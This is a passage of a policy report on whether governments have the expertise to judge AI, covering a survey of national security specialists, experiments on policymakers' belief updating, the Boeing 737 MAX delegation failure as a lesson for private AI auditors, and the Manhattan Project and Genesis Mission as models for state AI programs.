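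More than 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and most used AI tools several times a week, so they were not typical generalists. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also runs a campaign to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. None of this makes the numbers false, but the average official at the Treasury or the State Department might answer differently.

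The survey's most quoted figure, given in the institute's press release, is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. The percentage covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, less than a third of the 111. Of the 56, 16% put the risk and their limit in the same range, so they may have thought the risk slightly below the limit. Only 45%, about 25 people, clearly put the risk above their limit.

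The answers were more moderate than that headline suggests. About a quarter of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and the same share were skeptical.

In answering the open questions, some respondents judged their colleagues harshly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote, and others thought the national security community underestimated how fast AI was improving. Some disagreed, including one who said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment. The respondents know their colleagues well, but nobody tested those colleagues, and a specialist who has been warning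 about AI for years is likely to think everyone else is slow to understand it.

The survey closed days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Respondents might now answer differently about whether operators can control an AI agent, but someone would have to repeat the survey to measure any change.

### How officials handle evidence

Experiments on other topics give a better idea of how officials change their minds. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people at development workshops, by video call and at the headquarters of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly program officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and staff of aid agencies.

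Interviewers asked each person to estimate how much a program such as cash payments to families would raise school enrollment, and to assign probabilities to the possible results. They then showed the person two imaginary study results. One result was randomly set two percentage points above or below the person's prediction, and the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Finally, the person estimated the effect again.

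Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of how to combine old beliefs with new evidence. Under the rule,

**new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)**

where k is the old variance divided by the sum of the old variance and the study's variance. Variance measures uncertainty, so a precise study has a small variance and moves the estimate further. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points, with a variance of 1, and a study reports a gain of 4. If the study's variance is also 1, k is one half and the official should move to 3. If the study is much less precise, with a variance of 9, k is one tenth and the official should move only to 2.2.

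The participants paid too little attention to this difference, and they changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two biases together could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfect reasoner with the same starting beliefs would. The range that participants were 95% sure contained the true effect was 31% narrower than the evidence justified.

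Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they reported knowing less about the programs. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups. This suggests that researchers began with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence, and that they were no better than policymakers at handling new evidence. But the sample included only about 85 policymakers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

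Neglect of precision matters for AI because so much of the evidence is imprecise. An official who reads evidence as these participants did would give AISI's three-day test of Claude Opus 4.6 nearly as much weight as a three-month test. The effect of the bias toward good news is harder to predict. Good news about an aid program is that it works, but officials may disagree about what counts as good news in AI. One may welcome a finding that a model is safe, while another, whose career is built on the dangers of AI, may welcome a finding that it is unsafe.

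Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested whether political views affect how officials read numbers. They emailed a long survey to staff of the World Bank and of DfID, then the British aid ministry, and got 2,878 responses. The response rates, 43% and 72%, were high for busy professionals.

Their test adapted an American experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues. In one version of that experiment, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because about 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others. A hasty reader can miss this by noticing only that many more users improved.

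Banuri and colleagues showed a fifth of their participants a table about skin cream. The rest saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a higher minimum wage on the incomes of the poor. They also randomly switched the labels so that the numbers supported the opposite conclusion. They found that people's prior views on redistribution influenced what they thought the minimum wage numbers showed, even though the arithmetic was identical in every version. Nobody was paid for a correct answer, and officials might take more care with a real decision. But they would also be under pressure from colleagues, ministers and budgets to reach a particular conclusion.

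The same research found that officials took more risks when the questions described outcomes as losses rather than gains. Jay Clayton's warning about the risk of not being first presents a slowdown as a loss. If the finding carries over, officials who think of AI policy in those terms may accept more danger than if they saw the same choice as keeping a lead they already have. *The Biases of Policymakers*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, also reports that sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered, influenced the officials.

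Evidence sometimes changes what officials do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, run through their national confederation. In one, mayors and other municipal officials were willing to spend their own money to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In another, the researchers told some mayors that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes and gave them template letters, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy.

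Hjort and colleagues also found that mayors valued larger studies more but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In the United States, Nakajima (2021) found that state and local education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. But they had no preference between experiments and observational studies, even though observational studies are usually weaker evidence about causes. An official with the same preferences might give a controlled evaluation of a model no more weight than a large collection of user reports.

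Tax reminders are an easy case because they are cheap and a mayor can see within months whether they worked. Nobody can check a belief about AGI that quickly, and acting on it may cost billions. The experiments show that officials can learn from research, but it would be unwise to expect them to learn about AI as quickly.

### Why officials might get it wrong

People who work with officials offer at least seven explanations for officials' mistakes about AI. Researchers have tested parts of some of these explanations, but apparently never on officials' beliefs about AI.

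In laboratory studies since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that ordinary people underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Over a two-year posting, AISI's older doubling time of eight months would multiply a frontier model's capability by 8, while its newer figure of four months would multiply it by 64. An official who arrived with the older figure in mind would be badly wrong by the end, even with perfect arithmetic. This tendency to underestimate growth may explain officials' views of AI, but that is still a conjecture. Officials could also make the opposite mistake, assuming that every doubling will continue and predicting abilities that never arrive.

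Vague terms are a plausible but conjectured cause of officials' mistakes about AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that their respondents' dates for AGI are close to those of professional forecasters. But one of the two forecasts they cite, from the prediction site Metaculus, is about "weakly general" AI, which is easier to achieve than the human-level ability in every domain that they asked about. Trump's order to write "super intelligence" for all AI adds to the confusion, because the term now also covers software that answers questions about tax forms.

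Many of the officials surveyed blamed briefings from companies. They wrote that the government has no independent way of evaluating models and that policymakers struggle to separate promotion from fact. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that they worry this dependence leaves the government open to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies do have an incentive to misrepresent their models, and this can produce errors in both directions. A company may exaggerate its models' power to investors and play down their dangers to a regulator. But nobody has compared the beliefs of officials briefed by companies with those of officials briefed by others, so the effect of company briefings on the accuracy of officials' beliefs is unproven.

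Campaigners also want officials to reach a particular conclusion, though they don't profit from a model's sales as companies do. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum on AGI for policymakers in the US Capitol, which the Federation describes in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). ControlAI, a British campaign group, has approached hundreds of lawmakers about the danger of extinction. It also drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

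Outdated tools at work could mislead officials about AI, because someone who has tried only an old chatbot will probably underrate a new agent. Many federal employees in the talent surge's small survey lacked the tools to build or test AI. Poor understanding could also be the reason offices lack good tools, though nobody has tested either explanation. Local government staff in ICMA's survey said that poor understanding held back adoption, so the offices that know least about AI may be the last to get good tools.

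Job rotation leaves generalists little time to learn a subject, but it too is only a conjectured cause of mistaken beliefs. It might help, because a newcomer with no opinions may accept that things have changed more quickly than an expert who formed firm views in 2020. A researcher could test this quite cheaply by asking officials the same factual questions and comparing their answers by time in post.

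Political signals have the best direct evidence, because Banuri and colleagues tested working officials and found the effect. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats supported AI regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans. That difference reflects values as well as facts, so it does not show that either party is misinformed. The experiment on officials suggests only that once a party adopts a position on AI risk, its officials may read the same test result differently from their opponents. That would be a particular problem in Washington, where some officials have already judged Anthropic's safety claims partly by the company's politics.

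When experts disagree, officials have no obvious authority to follow. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two professors together, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that nobody could control a superintelligent system. A committee member could not determine whether such a system is controllable by comparing their credentials. An official may side with the expert whose views they like better, or decide that nobody knows anything and do nothing. Both reactions are plausible, but how common they are is unknown.

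In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. So an official who underestimated AI over the past few years may have been listening to experts, and replacing that official with a specialist would not necessarily have helped. The panel's error is a reason to plan for AGI arriving before its forecast date of 2050, but it does not prove that date is too late, because a model can do very well on benchmarks and still fail at much of what a job requires.

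### Training, briefings and demonstrations

The easiest remedy is to present findings differently. In a follow-up experiment, Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. People also responded more to results when they were given more detail about the spread. A testing body could likewise state how many times it ran a test and how often the model misbehaved, since an official who doesn't know what a confidence interval is will probably still understand that five runs are few.

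When Banuri and colleagues had officials talk a problem through together, this also appeared to reduce some of their biases. But the researchers observe that officials are often good at choosing sympathetic reviewers and setting an agenda that leads to the answer they want, which can have the opposite effect. They also cite research showing that American judges vote more ideologically when the same party appointed everyone on the panel. A discussion of AI risk would therefore be more useful if it included people who disagree about it.

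There is some evidence that training courses help policymakers, but it comes from teaching statistics, not AI. Vivalt and Coville cite studies in which teaching policymakers econometrics (the use of statistics to study cause and effect) or giving them decision aids had some success in improving how they responded to evidence. An econometrics course could help an official read an evaluation, but it would not explain how developers train a model. Even an hour's lesson on training might correct the belief that developers program models line by line, because the explanation is short and nobody has a political reason to resist it. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive would be much harder to change, and a good course should probably leave students less certain of them.

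ControlAI's campaign is the best-documented effort to brief lawmakers about advanced AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives a later total of more than 140, 42% of them members of the House of Commons. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reported that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and that over 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition.

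*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes an amendment on AI emergencies that 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored, including at least two who had signed ControlAI's statement. ControlAI treats a public stance as a sign that a lawmaker understands the problem, but a signature is better evidence of agreement than of understanding. Lawmakers who accept a briefing may also be worried already. ControlAI has shown that persistent briefing can win political support, but showing that it makes beliefs more accurate would require asking lawmakers factual questions before and after a briefing, including some where the alarming answer is wrong.

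An official who watches AISI's red team break a model's safeguards in a demonstration will find it hard to keep believing that a developer can simply program the model to refuse. But one vivid success may also persuade the official that the attack always works. People who overlook the precision of a study's estimates could easily make the same mistake with a demonstration. The demonstrator can guard against this by also showing failed attempts and stating the overall success rate. No published trial seems to have measured whether such demonstrations help officials judge AI more accurately.

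The evidence for seconded scientists is similarly thin. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, where lawmakers can ask them basic questions without embarrassment. Jade Leung played a similar role for the British prime minister while she worked for both Downing Street and AISI. But offices that ask for a scientist probably differ from those that don't, so comparing the two would not reveal what the scientist contributed. The researchers in Vivalt and Coville's study were also about as biased as the other participants in handling new results. A seconded scientist would bring knowledge the office lacks, but an office that relies on only one scientist may adopt that person's view of AGI along with the technical facts.

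Governments could test these remedies at little cost. When a course or secondment program has more applicants than places, an agency can choose by lottery who goes first, then ask those who have taken part and those still waiting the same questions a few months later. The Brazilian researchers ran a much larger experiment with mayors, who are at least as busy as civil servants, so a trial of this size should be feasible.

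## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the company's engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, was short of engineers and had let Boeing's employees do much of the checking on the new plane. Some current proposals for overseeing frontier AI would similarly have private auditors do the checking.

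Investigators have examined the MAX far more closely than anyone has examined an AI agency. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international reviewers and the Transportation Department's inspector general agreed with many of its findings about the FAA.

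### Company engineers with government authority

US law allows the FAA to delegate inspections and tests to qualified private individuals, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Under the older arrangement, it appointed engineers one by one. Many worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, a program under which it authorizes a whole company to run a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. Experienced companies such as Boeing could appoint the unit's members with little involvement from the FAA.

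To get a plane certified, the manufacturer first submits plans for showing that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA decides which items to check itself and which to delegate. On a delegated item, an authorized company engineer reviews the evidence and decides whether the design complies. The FAA is then supposed to review that work, concentrating on the greatest risks, before it issues the certificate. Delegation was meant to leave familiar, low-risk designs to the company so that the FAA's engineers had time for new or dangerous ones.

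Boeing paid and supervised the engineers who judged its designs for the government, who worked in a unit of about 1,500 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw the unit, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. That is about one government engineer for every 62 people in Boeing's unit. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programs, and some of them were new engineers with little experience of certification. These staff had to audit Boeing's unit and also check the items the FAA had kept for itself.

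The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The items that the FAA first kept and later handed over included safety documents for MCAS, a piece of flight-control software.

### What happened to MCAS

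The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. The MCAS software compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down when nothing was wrong. On the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor made it do this more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

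In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software. According to the minutes, emphasizing that MCAS was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact." Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The group decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. A Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan.

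Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had never hidden MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly mentioned the software by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had told them it was new. The international reviewers also found that the FAA had some knowledge of it. However, the information reached separate groups in fragments, and the agency's engineers could not have learned from the certification documents what signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

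Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and, in March 2016, redesigned it with more power over the stabilizer. Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe this. The House committee traced which parts of the FAA knew about the redesign before the first crash.

| FAA office | Its part in the certification | What it knew of the redesign |
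|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversaw Boeing's unit, to which it had delegated the MCAS approvals | Nothing, because Boeing had not told it |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set the training that pilots would need | Nothing, and it let Boeing delete MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Supplied test pilots for certification flights | Its staff knew, because the change affected their tests, but they did not tell the other offices |

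Several of Boeing's authorized engineers also knew that, early in the program, a company test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result "catastrophic." They did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. In 2016 an authorized engineer asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, decided that the software broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, but the FAA never heard about this concern either.

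The formal analysis of what could go wrong also reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The agency received only a summary, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the agency's engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special study of it. That study would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

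The inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* quotes the finding that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An agency can therefore follow its own procedure and still approve a plane without fully understanding a system that could cause it to crash.

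### What more engineers could have done

The international reviewers said only that the staff shortage "may have contributed" to the FAA's having too few specialists on the project. They recommended that the agency have enough experienced engineers that it would never have to delegate an item merely because it had nobody to check it. They also found that the FAA had very few certification staff who specialized in how people interact with machines, which was a central problem in both crashes.

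With more engineers, the FAA could have kept the review of the MCAS documents and had time to read them. But new engineers in the oversight office would not necessarily have learned of the redesign from the test pilots, who worked in another office. Boeing had also presented MCAS as a small change to a familiar system, so a larger staff might still have given it low priority. The shortage did the most harm by making the FAA depend on Boeing to identify which parts of the plane deserved attention.

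The authorized engineers had reasons to keep quiet. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure," and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX told the committee they knew of the survey but did not regard pressure as a significant problem. Company rules also required an authorized engineer to try to resolve a problem inside Boeing's unit before going to the FAA. The new program had deliberately reduced direct contact between these engineers and the FAA, partly to spare the agency's few experts a large number of inquiries.

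Some FAA engineers felt overmatched as well. In an agency survey, one said of meetings with Boeing, "It feels like we are showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Among respondents in the certification service, 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the aviation safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. However, the committee also found a problem that hiring more specialists would not have solved, which was that senior FAA managers had in some cases overruled their own specialists to Boeing's benefit, including in one about the MAX's rudder cables.

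Unlike AISI, the FAA had all the legal power it needed. Boeing could not sell the plane to American airlines without the agency's approval. In a settlement with the agency that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid a $12 million fine over earlier safety and quality problems and agreed that the two top managers of its authorized unit would not advocate for the company. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so the fine was unlikely to change its behavior much.

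### The defense of delegation and the reform law

Aviation regulators around the world delegate for good reasons. A manufacturer's engineers know its planes better than any outsider. If the FAA had replaced Boeing's whole unit with 1,500 full-time staff at $250,000 each, the per-person figure used earlier for CAISI, it would have spent $375 million a year on one company and had to recruit many of those staff from Boeing.

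Delegation also coincided with an excellent safety record. In the decade or so before the reviewers reported in 2019, US airlines had only one passenger death. Worldwide, airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Even the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* acknowledges the FAA's historically excellent record. The record is weaker evidence for the 2005 program in particular, because many of the planes in service were certified under the older arrangement. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve some of the credit.

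The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is sufficiently involved. Under this view, the FAA's mistake was to delegate more than it could supervise. The review did not say whether the program was a good idea in general.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it. After the House inquiry, it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 with support from both parties (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report*, 2021). The law requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who join a company's unit and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and authorized money for the FAA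 to hire more specialists.

Two months later, the inspector general found that the FAA still had limited engineering resources and did not yet thoroughly oversee Boeing's authorized employees, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The law was too new to have fixed either problem. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reorganized its unit, leaving managers fewer chances to retaliate against authorized engineers, though managers could still do so through decisions on pay and furloughs. Even a better-staffed FAA could not have removed that weakness while Boeing still employed the engineers.

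### Private auditors for AI

Officials who want private auditors to check AI companies have the same motive as the FAA. The government cannot hire enough specialists to do all the work itself. An auditor's value depends on who picks it, who pays it and whether anyone in government can judge its report.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, a developer would need an auditor licensed by CAISI but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. An independent firm has a clear advantage over Boeing's unit because its staff do not work for the company they are checking. But if developers can choose among the licensed firms and pay them directly, a firm known for harsh reports may lose business to a more lenient one. CAISI could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee it charges every developer.

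CAISI would also have to recognize when an auditor has done poor work. It has some of the specialists it would need, but they are already busy testing models. The FAA's Boeing office had the same two jobs, and its staff could not do both properly. The larger budget in the draft bill might pay for enough people if Congress appropriated the money and CAISI could fill the posts.

Taking away a bad auditor's license could be difficult too. The FAA seldom removed the engineers it had authorized. In one case, it refused to renew an engineer's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about his work. CAISI might hesitate even longer, because few firms can evaluate a frontier model and losing one could leave several developers without an auditor.

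The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. No court can enforce it, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can change auditors or drop the arrangement without breaking the law. An audit under the accord could still help a company's directors, who need to know about risks their engineers have missed. It would help the government only if the company shared the full report with officials who could understand it.

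Anthropic and OpenAI pledged the same month to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Embedded evaluators could see much more than testers who receive an early copy of a model for three days. They might hear about a late change that no document mentions, as the FAA's test pilots did with the MCAS redesign. For the government to benefit, the evaluators would need a contact at CAISI or AISI and the right to speak to that person without the company's permission. The reviewers of the MAX recommended that Boeing's authorized engineers have the same direct access to the FAA. But the pledges are voluntary, so a company can end them, and evaluators who know this may be reluctant to report bad news.

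State measures on AI audits, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, raise the same questions, and most states probably have even fewer people than CAISI who could answer them. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let people report misconduct to it. An agency can keep such a register without employing a machine-learning engineer, and the register would help expose dishonest auditors. It would help less with honest auditors who run the wrong tests, because only an expert could assess that kind of complaint.

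The MAX case also suggests a rule that any of these arrangements could adopt at little expense: developers should have to report significant changes in their models to the auditor and the government, and someone independent of the developer should decide whether to repeat the tests. Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had decided how closely to look at it. An AI developer may likewise keep adjusting a model after outsiders have tested an early copy, or connect it to new tools after release.

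### Where the comparison fails

Aviation regulators have detailed standards for aircraft, which they have revised over decades of accident investigations. An authorized engineer at Boeing could at least compare a design with a written rule. AI auditors have few settled rules, so they will have to judge what counts as safe enough, which takes more skill than checking compliance. A government official who reviews their work will need much of the same skill.

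Aviation rules did not prevent the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, a design can meet every applicable rule and still be unsafe. If that is true of an airliner, passing a short list of required tests would offer even weaker assurance that an AI model is safe.

Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, so a better-staffed FAA office would have had nearly five years to ask questions. Outside testers of AI models often have only days. An AI agency therefore has to decide which items it will check itself, and hire the people to check them, before the model arrives.

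Aviation regulators also get clearer evidence from accidents than AI regulators do. The flight data from the two MAX crashes led investigators to MCAS, and the FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash. When an AI system helps someone attack a company or design a poison, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Regulators also can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it.

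## Running a national AI program: the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission and proposals for a state-led AGI project

To build the atomic bomb, the US Army relied on outside experts at least as heavily as the FAA relied on Boeing, and it had a working weapon in under three years. The Trump administration has compared its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project, and several writers want or expect the US government to build AGI in a similar way. How far the comparison holds depends on how the Army found people with expertise its officers lacked, and on whether a government could find AI researchers the same way.

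### How the Army got its physicists

Most of the physicists were easily persuaded that the bomb mattered. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a refugee from Hungary, drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Many of the scientists who joined later had fled Hitler or Mussolini, and the war had interrupted their ordinary research. Vannevar Bush, the electrical engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, had put many of them under contract at their own universities before the Army took charge of the project.

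According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush needed the Army because the work had to be secret, which favored the armed forces, and because the Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants. In September 1942 the Army gave the job to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon. Groves was not a physicist, but he could read blueprints and recognize when a contractor was stalling.

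He also had unusual authority. Within days of his appointment he obtained the power to claim the highest wartime priority for scarce materials. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed a supervisory committee of seven or nine people. Groves asked for three, because he could keep three people well informed, and he got his way. Bush chaired the committee, with James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, as his alternate. Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman also advised Groves directly. When scientists brought him competing proposals, he could ask someone who understood the physics and did not work in either group.

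The Manhattan Project grew to 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after it had existed mostly on paper, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand at most. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, which is probably the basis for the "well over 600,000 people" in the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. The number of individuals may be lower, because some people could have been hired twice.

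Most of those hires replaced people who had left. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost 20% of its workers in an average month, so a typical worker stayed about five months. Only 2% of those who resigned complained about wages; illness, poor conditions and other jobs were all more common reasons. A project can survive losing carpenters at this rate, but the same turnover among the few hundred people who understood the bomb would have ruined the Manhattan Project.

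The Manhattan Project cost $2.19 billion through 1946, or roughly $30 billion in 2012 dollars. More than 90% of that was spent on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. Scarce experts accounted for a small share of the payroll, which was itself only part of the budget.

### Plants the government owned and others ran

The Army owned the main production plants and Los Alamos, but it hired companies and universities to run them.

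| Site | Work | Operator during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | University of California |
| Metallurgical Laboratory, Chicago | Reactor research | University of Chicago |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | DuPont |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium with magnets | Tennessee Eastman |
| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium by gaseous diffusion | Union Carbide |

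Under this arrangement, the government pays the costs and sets the goals, while the contractor hires staff and manages daily work. A scientist at Los Alamos could work for the University of California without becoming a civil servant. The best record of the split between government and contractor staff dates from the end of 1946, when the Army handed the project to the new Atomic Energy Commission. A history quoted in *How many employees on Manhattan Project?*, a forum thread, lists 254 officers, 1,688 enlisted men, 3,950 government workers and about 37,800 contractor employees. That is about one person on the government's payroll for every six contractor employees. Some of the enlisted men were guards or technicians, so the ratio overstates how many people supervised contractors.

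The contractors also contributed their own engineering judgment. Physicists in Chicago designed the first Hanford reactor to hold about 1,500 tubes of uranium. DuPont's engineers, who distrusted calculations for a machine nobody had built, added about 500 more, which some physicists thought wasteful. The reactor shut down soon after it started in September 1944 because xenon, one of its waste products, was absorbing neutrons. The extra tubes supplied enough power to overcome this. Groves could not have foreseen the problem, but he had chosen a company whose engineers routinely allowed for mistakes.

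DuPont also had little to gain from misleading him, because it took a fee of one dollar above its costs and left Hanford soon after the war. An AI company that built AGI for the government would have customers, investors and a rival product to think about.

The arrangement continued after the war. The Energy Department, which inherited the laboratories, now has 17, and contractors run all but one. Computer scientists at Oak Ridge or Argonne are therefore not subject to the General Schedule pay scale or the federal application process that CAISI's recruits go through.

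### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The Energy Department must build a platform that combines its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models, and use it on problems such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology. The department's stated aim is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering" within a decade.

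The Genesis Mission applies AI to science and does not oversee the companies that develop frontier models. The order gives the Energy Department no duty to test those companies' models before release and no power to restrict them. It does require strict vetting of people who want to use the government's platform.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership under the order, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, is responsible for carrying it out. Wright put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, in charge. Gil spent 22 years at IBM and became its director of research, according to C3 News Mag's *The Genesis Mission*. He is a better example of a technically trained chief than any of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders.

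Gil could draw on an existing workforce. The ten laboratories under his Office of Science have 28,445 staff and a combined operating budget of $9.8 billion, according to Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*. Most of these staff do not work on the mission, but a laboratory can move a specialist onto a Genesis project without advertising a federal job. Universities also supply many of the people who work on the mission. Of the 278 projects that the department selected in July 2026, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. The department can still cancel during negotiations, so selection does not guarantee funding.

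The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) brought the total number of awards to 297 in October. More than 5,000 teams had applied, Gil said at an event described in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, so about 6% succeeded. Twelve of the October projects share $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. One of them, led by Fermilab, aims to cut the design time for certain specialized chips from months to minutes.

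The Genesis Mission has large funding commitments, but its money from Congress is less secure. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have committed $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and model access. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, which is less than Gil wanted but almost 47 times CAISI's annual appropriation. In late November the department was operating on temporary funding due to expire on December 11.

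Some scientists may also be losing research funding to the mission. Kratsios acknowledged in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). But Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

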